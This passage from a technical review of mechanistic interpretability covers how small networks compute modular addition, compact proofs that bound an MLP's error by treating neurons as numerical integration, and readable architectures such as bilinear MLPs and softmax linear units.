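where A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. The useful term is cos(A+B), which depends only on the sum of a and b. The neuron's outgoing weight for answer c is a third wave, cos(wc + φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, multiplying the useful term by this weight produces half of cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock's score, and all the phases drop out. Every other term keeps a phase that varies at random from neuron to neuron, so those terms largely cancel when many neurons add up.

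Gromov also trained networks by ordinary gradient descent and found that their phases clustered around the same rule. A theorem in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani and colleagues, 2024), restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It applies to squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. If such a network makes the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer as large as possible, every neuron must have this cosine form and obey the phase rule, and the network must use every frequency. The theorem limits the size of the weights with an unusual measure, so it does not directly describe standard training.

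Gromov's weights work for ReLU neurons too, though only with more of them, and Gromov offered no proof. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why ReLU can stand in for squaring. They start from the identity

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

In a wide network with evenly spread phases, the linear halves cancel and the absolute values remain. Like squaring, the absolute value treats z and −z alike. For a neuron with the same phase φ for both inputs, it gives

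|cos A + cos B| = 2 · |cos((A+B)/2)| · |cos((A−B)/2)|

The first factor completes one cycle each time A + B goes around the circle, so it contains a wave in a + b, which the addition rule needs. The second is the pizza's extra factor.

He and colleagues tested the idea on a ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23. After training, they replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² and z⁴, but fell to 4.1% with z and 3.6% with z³, about the same as guessing among 23 answers. The part of the ReLU that treats z and −z alike is therefore essential, but that part's exact shape matters little.

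For squaring neurons, they also worked out what one neuron adds to the score of answer c. Up to a constant multiple, it is

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. He et al. compare the sum over all neurons to a majority vote, in which each neuron is unreliable but the errors cancel. They prove that if every frequency has the same number of neurons and the phases are balanced, the total score for c is proportional to a sum that starts at −1 and gains p/2 if c ≡ a + b, p/4 if c ≡ 2a, and p/4 if c ≡ 2b (mod p).

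The vote therefore leaves two false peaks. For 3 + 4 mod 5, the correct answer, 2, gets 1.5. The answers 1 and 3 (twice 3 and twice 4, modulo 5) get 0.25 each, and the other two get −1. The false peaks are always lower than the true one, so the network still picks the correct answer. The proof covers squaring neurons and perfect balance, and the link to ReLU networks is supported by experiments such as the swaps.

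### Before and after the ReLU

McCracken and colleagues fitted first-layer neurons with a simpler formula than Nanda and colleagues had used. The simpler formula is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no products. It fitted well in the vast majority of cases, both in transformers with constant or ordinary attention and in plain MLPs. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with the fitted waves, the networks generally kept their accuracy.

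A later paper by some of the same researchers presents this as a contrast with Nanda and colleagues' quadratic formulas. Much of the contrast arises because McCracken and colleagues fitted each neuron's value before the ReLU, while Nanda and colleagues fitted it after. A neuron can receive a plain sum of waves and output something nearly quadratic, because the ReLU adds the quadratic terms. The fits do conflict over attention. If two heads had already multiplied the waves, the neurons' inputs should contain products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues rarely needed product terms to fit the first layer. They did need them in later layers of deeper transformers.

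They also propose that all these networks share one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that a number's remainders for suitable smaller divisors determine the number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

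A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful smaller divisors for grouping numbers, but a frequency can group them approximately. At k = 14, numbers that are 8 apart sit at almost the same point on the circle, so a neuron with that frequency responds almost equally to 0, 8 and 16. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different set, and the summed scores are highest for the number that fits them all. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about that rate.

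One-layer MLPs that received a and b as raw labels learned all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, but adding a trainable embedding or another layer cut the number sharply. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. This effect may help explain why Gromov's networks use every frequency and Nanda's use only a handful.

The shared algorithm is compatible with the clock, pizza and majority-vote explanations because it is a higher-level description that, by design, leaves out how weights produce activations. This makes it useful for comparing networks but less useful for decoding an MLP, since very different sets of weights would fit it.

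### Whether the clock exists

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the clock interpretation. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape that all pairs of numbers (a, b) form in each group's inputs. A clock should produce a circle, because only the sum of a and b would matter, while a pizza should produce a filled disc of midpoints.

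They found discs with both constant and ordinary attention. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the examples they plotted, which included a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave nearly identical distributions of phases. Only an MLP that received a and b through separate weights behaved differently, with points that formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. The researchers conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

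Zhong and colleagues identified the published network as a clock, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pizza's shape in it. Both sets of measurements can still be right, because Zhong and colleagues looked at the output scores and how they respond to small changes, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs. Networks with the same first-layer shape may process it differently afterwards. The case against the clock is also weaker for Nanda's original network, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, not 30%, and used twice as many neurons. Their theorem, which allows only a disc or a torus, assumes that each neuron receives a plain sum of waves. Their measurements support that assumption for the networks they trained, but it would fail for a network whose attention had already multiplied the waves.

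### Cosines or square waves

All of these accounts describe the weights as smooth waves. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that the incoming weights of ReLU networks with 256 neurons and p = 97 were closer to square waves. The weights jumped between a high and a low value and took intermediate values only near the jumps. The phases still followed Gromov's rule.

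Swaroop then built networks from scratch with each type of wave. With 128 ReLU neurons, square incoming waves gave 79.7% accuracy and cosines gave 74.8%. With squaring neurons, cosines did better, reaching 99.97%. This may explain why ReLU networks learn square waves, though the difference is modest and disappears in wide networks. It does not explain why He and colleagues saw nearly perfect cosines in a ReLU network. The two studies differed in modulus, width, training data and the way the inputs entered the network. Swaroop still found square waves after varying the modulus and width, so the training data and the way the inputs entered are more likely causes.

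Swaroop also trained networks on data with deliberately wrong labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, the networks memorized the training set but answered only 0.40% of the withheld pairs correctly, compared with 99.98% for networks trained on clean data. Swaroop then extracted each neuron's main frequency and phases from these networks and replaced the weights with ideal waves using those values. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The same procedure gave roughly chance accuracy on random weights, so the information came from the trained weights.

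Failed networks rebuilt with cosines instead of square waves still scored 94.3%, so the improvement came from the frequencies and phases rather than the square shape. These were already present in the failed networks, which could not use them properly. Similarly, early in training on clean labels, networks that had just memorized the training pairs got essentially none of the withheld pairs right, but versions rebuilt with square waves scored 85%. Nanda and colleagues had also found that the useful circuit formed gradually before accuracy jumped, and that the jump came while the network was discarding what it had memorized.

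The 95.8% figure is weak evidence of how the failed networks arrive at their answers. A network that is right on 95.8% of the withheld pairs and one that is right on 0.40% can give the same answer on at most 4.6% of them. The rebuilt network is therefore a poor description of the original's behaviour, even though it solves the task much better. Anyone who extracts a clean algorithm from a network has to check whether the algorithm reproduces the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

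### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be done in sequence and undone. The ways of reordering a list form another group. If networks solved every group task by the same method, an explanation of how they solve one would apply to the others.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed such a method. The network would represent each operation as a matrix and combine two operations by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so Nanda's algorithm is a special case. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and reached a different explanation. The networks' circuits used cosets, which for permutations are sets such as "all reorderings that move the first item to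 third place".

McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that the matrix method is universal. They have a stake in the dispute, because they conjecture that exact or approximate cosets underlie networks trained on any group, and Stander's result is their main support outside modular addition. They acknowledge that they have not tested the many groups between simple modular addition and full permutations. The dispute is a warning for anyone trying to decode an MLP, because researchers who studied the same kind of network under the same conditions inferred different algorithms.

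### Where the waves run out

Even within modular arithmetic, how well the method works depends heavily on the task. Gromov's formula extends to any sum of a function of a and a function of b, such as a² + b², because the network only has to relabel its inputs before adding them. The formula can also handle a function applied to the sum, if that function is invertible. For (a + b)², it gets only about half the answers right, because a square has two roots.

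Gromov's networks learned to multiply a by b, but Gromov found no formula for their weights. One may well exist, since multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents. On a² + ab + b², networks reached about 97% accuracy on withheld pairs, but they got every answer right only when trained on more than 95% of all pairs. On a³ + ab² + b, accuracy on withheld pairs never rose above 1%, which is chance level for p = 97, so there was no general rule in the network to decode.

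In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers on Modular Polynomials*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) examined transformers trained on a range of modular polynomials. Many of the networks combined the wave patterns already known from simpler arithmetic. The researchers found no clear pattern for the difficult polynomials that do not factorize.

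## A proof about one MLP: neurons as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues had not explained how the ReLU neurons in a network with constant attention produce the pizza algorithm's scores, and Yip and colleagues worked this out. Each neuron adds one rectangle to an approximate area under a curve, and the area gives the score for an answer. From this explanation they derived a limit on the approximation error that holds for every input, without running the network on them.

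### When an explanation counts as compression

The standard of success comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a network on every input and counting the right answers proves its exact accuracy, but this brute-force proof is very long if there are many inputs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, but that bound is useless, or "vacuous". Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a lower bound close to the true accuracy with far less computation than brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

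*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability work, describes the checker as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, though a bad explanation can make it weaker. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers had one attention head and no MLP. Running all 64⁴ sequences (about 17 million) took roughly 2⁴⁷ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. The researchers found from the weights that the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number just below it, and copies what it attends to. They also proved that if a network is right on certain simpler versions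 of a sequence, with at most three distinct numbers, it is right on the sequence itself. Checking only the simpler sequences took about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and still guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

Proofs that relied on more of the explanation needed only about 2²¹ operations, but one of the better ones guaranteed just 70.2% accuracy. The main obstacle to shorter proofs was small leftover terms in the weights that followed no pattern the researchers could find. A proof has to allow for these terms combining in the most damaging way, even if their actual combined effect is small. Gross and colleagues left MLPs for future work.

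Brute force on an MLP block means multiplying through the weight matrices once for each input. With n inputs, d_mlp neurons and a residual stream of d_model entries, that takes O(n · d_mlp · d_model) operations, where O ignores constant factors. Yip and colleagues aimed for O(d_mlp · d_model + n), which means reading each weight once and then doing a small, fixed amount of work for each input. In their network, n is 59² = 3,481, d_mlp is 512 and d_model is 128, so the two expressions come to about 228 million and 69,000.

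### One frequency per neuron and a doubled phase

Yip and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo p = 59. It saw 80% of the pairs in training and gets all 3,481 right. Its attention is constant, so nothing nonlinear happens before the ReLU. Apart from small extra terms, each neuron's input is the average of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. Zhong and colleagues had found the pizza algorithm in networks of this kind.

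The raw weights are hard to read. The workshop poster *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, lists 44 neurons from such a network. The first is ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are two coordinates of the input, and the other 43 have much the same form with different numbers.

When the weights are written as waves, for most neurons in the main network one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input, and one frequency explains more than 98% of the variance in its outgoing weights. These two frequencies are almost always the same, so Yip and colleagues could sort the neurons into four groups, one for each of the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

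Within a group, a neuron's input is a wave in a plus the same wave in b, both shifted by an angle φ, the input phase. Its outgoing weights form a wave in c, the candidate answer, shifted by an output phase ψ. For frequency 12, ψ was almost exactly 2φ, with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). This is Gromov's phase rule for the case where a and b have the same input phase.

The doubling is visible in the poster's raw numbers. Leaving out the constants, one neuron computes −1.180x + 1.052y and another computes 1.134x − 0.862y. Their input weights point in almost opposite directions, yet their outgoing weights along the same output direction are both positive, at 1.337 and 1.117. Their input phases differ by about half a turn, so their output phases differ by about a full turn, which makes them nearly equal.

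The phases also cover the whole circle. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons in the group. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049 radians, almost as large as the average, which is roughly what randomly scattered phases would give. The coverage is therefore uniform overall, but the spacing is uneven.

### From a sum over neurons to an area

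In this section, k stands for 2π/p times the frequency number, which the previous section called w. Averaging the two input waves gives

½ [cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)] = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so it can be set aside for now. The neuron applies the ReLU to the second factor and adds the result to the score of each answer c with weight cos(kc + 2φ). Because the phases cover the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over φ:

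∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is two thirds of the clock's score.

To derive the identity, replace φ with θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. This only changes where on the circle the integral starts, so the limits can stay the same. Write D for k(a+b−c). The second factor in the integral becomes

cos(2θ − D) = cos D · cos 2θ + sin D · sin 2θ

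The sine part integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign. This leaves cos D times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. The ReLU is zero except between −π/2 and π/2, where the product equals (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2. Its integral is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3.

When the factor set aside earlier, cos(k(a−b)/2), is negative, it flips the sign of the cosine inside the ReLU. The integral doesn't change, because adding π to φ flips the sign back and adds a full turn to 2φ. So only the factor's absolute value matters, and |cos(k(a−b)/2)| is the extra factor in the pizza formula.

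Numerical integration approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. Suppose that a + b = c = 0, so that c is the correct answer, and that the neurons are evenly spaced. Each rectangle then has height ReLU(cos φ) · cos 2φ and width 2π divided by the number of neurons.

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height | Present with 8 neurons | Present with 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
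| ±22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 each | no | yes |
| ±45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| ±67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 each | no | yes |
| ±90° and beyond | 0 | varies | 0 | yes | yes |
| **Sum of heights × width** | | | | **1 × 0.785 = 0.785** | **1.765 × 0.393 = 0.693** |

The exact area is 0.667, so going from 8 to 16 neurons cuts the error from 18% to 4%.

In the trained network, the rectangles are at irregular phases and have unequal widths, which depend on the size of each neuron's weights. Yip and colleagues measured the resulting error on every input and found it to be 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons do about as well on the example above, so the trained network uses many more neurons than a well-designed one would need for this accuracy.

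### What the proof guarantees

Measuring the error by running every input is still brute force. To get a guarantee with less computation, Yip and colleagues wrote ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 term integrates to zero at a neuron's main frequency, so they bounded the error of the absolute-value term.

The argument relies on the curve rising or falling by at most 2 per radian for any a, b and c. Each rectangle has the correct height at its own neuron's phase, so at a distance d from that phase it is off by at most 2d. Adding up these limits over all the rectangles bounds the total error. A second term accounts for the small differences between ψ and 2φ. Neither term depends on a, b or c, so a single pass over the neurons bounds the error for every input.

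| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Predicting that the neurons' combined output is always zero would give an average relative error of 1, so the guaranteed error bounds are informative, but they are more than ten times the actual errors.

Much of that gap comes from the uneven phases. For 116 evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, the slope argument alone would give an upper bound of about 0.20 on the relative error. For the real neurons at frequency 12, the same calculation gives about 0.69, because many rectangles are some distance from the phase that sets their height. Yip and colleagues lowered this bound to about 0.54. Because the curve repeats after half a turn, they could overlay the two halves of the circle and use narrower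 rectangles. The phase differences then added about 0.16 to the bound.

The bound also counts every deviation as harmful, even though crowded phases in one part of the circle partly offset sparse ones next to them. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate the size of this effect.

The guarantee also covers only part of the block. It leaves out the z/2 part of the ReLU, the constants added inside the neurons and information that bypasses the MLP along the residual stream. When Yip and colleagues applied the method to the full ReLU, the bounds at frequencies 18, 21 and 22 (0.37, 0.40 and 0.34) were still below 0.42, the error from always predicting zero. The bound at frequency 12 was 0.55, which is above that error and therefore vacuous. They list a bound that neglects no terms as future work. Without one, the proof does not guarantee that the network answers any particular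 share of sums correctly.

To see whether the main network was typical, they trained another 150 with different random initial weights and different training pairs. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron with a wave-like input had the same main frequency in its input and its outgoing weights. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions.

The remaining checks cover only those 100 networks. In 78 of them, the doubled phase held with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. The 100 networks had 358 frequency groups, and in 295 of these the actual errors were all below 0.1. For those 295, the median bound was 47% of the error from always predicting zero. The integral therefore describes most of the networks reasonably well, but the figures for the bound come from groups that had already been selected twice for fitting the explanation.

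### Why the scores look like the clock's

The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's answer scores, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. If the integral alone determined the scores, they should follow the pizza formula more closely. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the |z| part of the ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

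They trace the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron. Its frequency is almost always twice the main one, and its input phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. Neurons with main frequency 12, for example, also respond weakly at 24. Up to the strength of this wave, it adds the following to the score of answer c:

−(π/2) · cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1, so the second wave adds support for the correct answer where the pizza provides almost none. When a and b are close together, the second wave reduces support for the correct answer, but the pizza provides enough to outweigh the reduction. The scores therefore depend less on a − b, as in the clock. About 84% of neurons in the replication networks had a second wave at twice the main frequency.

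This contribution passes through the z/2 part of the ReLU, which the error bound leaves out. The proof covers the part of the MLP that follows the pizza formula, while the network's final scores are closer to the clock formula. Clock-like scores are therefore weak evidence that a network uses the clock algorithm, because this network produces them even though its constant attention cannot multiply the two inputs as that algorithm requires.

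### How much special structure the result needed

Yip and colleagues describe the general method as an "infinite-width lens", which treats the neurons as samples from a continuous family. This works only if the neurons can be ordered along a single variable so that neighboring neurons compute nearly the same function. Their weights must also match the gaps between them, as the widths of rectangles do in numerical integration.

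In the addition network, phase provides this variable, but only because each neuron has one main frequency. Constant attention also helps, because it makes the neuron's input a plain sum that splits into a part depending on a + b and a part depending on a − b. The researchers also knew the task, and roughly knew the output formula, before they started. Even so, they call the approach highly labour-intensive and say it would need automated tools to be practical.

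*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that, even on this task, training a lone ReLU neuron does not always produce a single frequency. For networks with square-wave weights, like those Swaroop found, the rectangles would have to approximate the area under a different curve.

Other results for ReLU networks on modular addition concern constructed weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with cosine weights, random phases and the phase-sum rule gives the correct answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. Swaroop proved a similar limit for both cosine and square waves. These theorems help explain why the weight patterns work, but they don't bound the error of a particular trained network.

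Around the same time, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) published the closest extension to other trained MLPs, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks with one hidden ReLU layer to combine two reorderings of five items. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether networks do this kind of task by multiplying matrices or by using cosets.

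Wu and colleagues found that each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small set, and that the reorderings only shuffle the vectors within the set. One such set has five vectors, so 25 neurons can cover every pair. The network can therefore compute a finite sum exactly, while the addition network has to approximate an integral over a continuous circle.

For the proof, they built an idealised network that follows this explanation perfectly. This network is symmetric, so running it once shows how far the correct answer leads on every input. They then calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must be right.

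With m neurons and |G| reorderings, this takes O(m|G|²) operations, compared with O(m|G|³) for brute force. In practice it took 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, which is a stronger kind of result than a bound on one part of an MLP, but it gave no guarantee for about half of them. Many of those deviate from the explanation in specific ways, and the researchers suspect that some approximate the sum by numerical integration, as the addition network does.

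A proof based on the coset explanation could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the explanation, because their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But they also repeated earlier researchers' supporting experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. Those experiments were therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, whereas a tight bound would have been strong evidence.

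More recent work has relaxed the requirements so that it can apply to other MLPs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate an MLP's average output from its weights by tracking means, covariances and higher-order statistics from layer to layer. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method outperformed sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. However, the weights in these tests were random, and an estimate of the average does not bound the output on any particular input.

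*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the compact-proof approach to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. It replaces the hand-made explanation with a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered on a given input, and counts the other features as error.

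In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the full model.

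## Changing or approximating the MLP so that its weights can be read

Yip and colleagues could explain their network because its neurons happened to line up around a circle. Other researchers have looked for methods that don't depend on such an arrangement. Some change the MLP block before training to make its weights easier to read. Others train an ordinary network, then either fit a more readable substitute to its MLP or split the MLP's weights into simpler parts.

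### Bilinear MLPs

The gated MLP blocks in recent language models pass one of their two lists of hidden numbers through a nonlinear function before multiplying the lists together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, remove that function. This leaves a bilinear MLP:

MLP(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

W, V and P are matrices, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit computes (w · x)(v · x), the product of two weighted sums of the input. Multiplying out the brackets turns every output into a quadratic form

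xᵀBx

where the entry of B in row i and column j is the weight on the product of input entries i and j. The order of the two entries doesn't affect their product, so B can be made symmetric by averaging it with its mirror image.

Suppose the input has just two entries, x and y, and one hidden unit multiplies them. The product xy has the matrix

B = [ 0 ½ ; ½ 0 ]

with a semicolon between the rows. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. This matrix has eigenvalue ½ along the direction that measures x + y and −½ along the direction that measures x − y. Rewriting the product in these directions gives

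xy = ½ · [(x + y)/√2]² − ½ · [(x − y)/√2]² = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

| x | y | Term from x + y | Term from x − y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 | −1 | 15 |
| 3 | −5 | 1 | −16 | −15 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

In the last row, only one input is present, and the two terms cancel.

The same rewriting works for any symmetric B. If its eigenvectors are v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the output is

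λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector can therefore be read as a pattern in the input. A close match to the pattern raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because of the square, the negative of the pattern has the same effect as the pattern itself. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so researchers can study each one separately.

This form also removes some of the ambiguity in ordinary weight tables. A different bilinear block could compute xy with two hidden units, one squaring x + y and the other squaring x − y. Its weights would differ but would multiply out to the same B, because a quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix. B therefore specifies exactly how the block maps input features to its output, but not which hidden units it uses.

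B can be large. With 512 input entries, a symmetric matrix has 131,328 separate weights for each output. The eigenvectors make a useful explanation only if a few of them account for most of that output.

### Tests on images and text

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. They drew the eigenvectors for each digit's output score as images. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

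Seeing a pen stroke in an image is subjective, but the researchers also used the eigenvectors to predict a failure. In a network trained without added noise, some eigenvectors responded to pixels at the outer edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. The researchers used these eigenvectors alone, without running the network, to construct a pattern of edge pixels that made the network misclassify digits.

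They also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The network has to output "True" if an image resembles one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. People who solved the original challenge needed the training data and a hint. But the comparison favours the bilinear network, because the method does not work on the original network. The task also suits the bilinear network because it squares the match between an image and an eigenvector, so a pattern and its negative get the same score.

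For text, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on simple stories. The layers' outputs don't come with a list of features, so the researchers obtained one from sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations using a few features at a time. They then examined an output feature that makes positive words more likely when a negation such as "not" appears in a negative context. The feature's matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the ½ and −½ of the product xy. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions largely cancel, as in the last row of the table. Sentiment and negation together produce a strong response, so the block is approximately multiplying the two.

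The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. Its two main eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, explaining less than half of the variance. In a broader test on three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most features, but only on inputs where the feature was active.

These figures also depend on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. So in a deep model, the method gets the interactions from the weights but the features from data. An eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal and a network's features may not be.

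### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared small language models trained on the same amount of text. The bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.332 for a model with a ReLU gate and 1.321 for one with SwiGLU, the gate used in many current models. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the differences almost disappeared.

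They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually making its gate linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. Neither experiment establishes how much performance would suffer in a model as large as those companies now deploy. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings, and proposes a modified gate intended to close the gap while keeping the readable structure.

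Each added bilinear layer doubles the number of input entries that the polynomials can multiply together, so two layers can multiply four and three can multiply eight. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) analysed a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. Their algorithm, which simplifies the layers jointly, could discard about 70% of the hidden dimensions without lowering accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction weight involved a constant instead of a second feature, so those layers were nearly linear. At every depth they tried, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than a ReLU network, although they describe the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks.

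For deep networks, writing out the whole polynomial can take too much computation. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids this by keeping each layer's weights separate and calculating properties of the full polynomial from them. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the same mathematics to features instead of the MLP, describing them with quadratic functions rather than single directions. The area is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only three substantive works on interpretability in its survey, including Pearce and colleagues'.

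Bilinear layers seem well suited to modular addition, where the difficult step is multiplying a wave in one number by a wave in the other. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network to add modulo 97 and measured how widely each spread its output over frequencies. Bilinear networks scored about 3.5, closer to the value of about 4.6 for an exact addition table, while ReLU networks scored below 2. Nema and colleagues conclude that the ReLU networks had memorised a few isolated frequencies. That conclusion doesn't follow from the score alone, because Nanda and colleagues' network used only five key frequencies and still answered nearly all withheld pairs correctly.

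Their evidence is stronger on a task where the target is the product of x₁ and x₂ plus the product of x₂ and x₃, with each x a group of inputs. Most active neurons in the bilinear network contributed to only one of the products, and the researchers could delete nearly all of the first product while keeping over 90% of the second. In the ReLU network, most neurons contributed to both, so removing one product damaged the other. However, a bilinear layer computes sums of products, so the target matched its structure. Nema and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may not appear in tasks without that structure.

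### Softmax linear units

An earlier attempt kept a nonlinearity but chose one that would encourage each neuron to represent a single feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the hidden numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. The MLP then multiplies each number by its share. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). So a feature concentrated in one neuron passes through, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes weak.

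On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which rescales the whole list after the softmax. They then compared ordinary and modified models with between one and 64 layers. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and looked for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

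In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 examined in each version. One neuron that passed, in a one-layer model, responded to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and its outgoing weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments.

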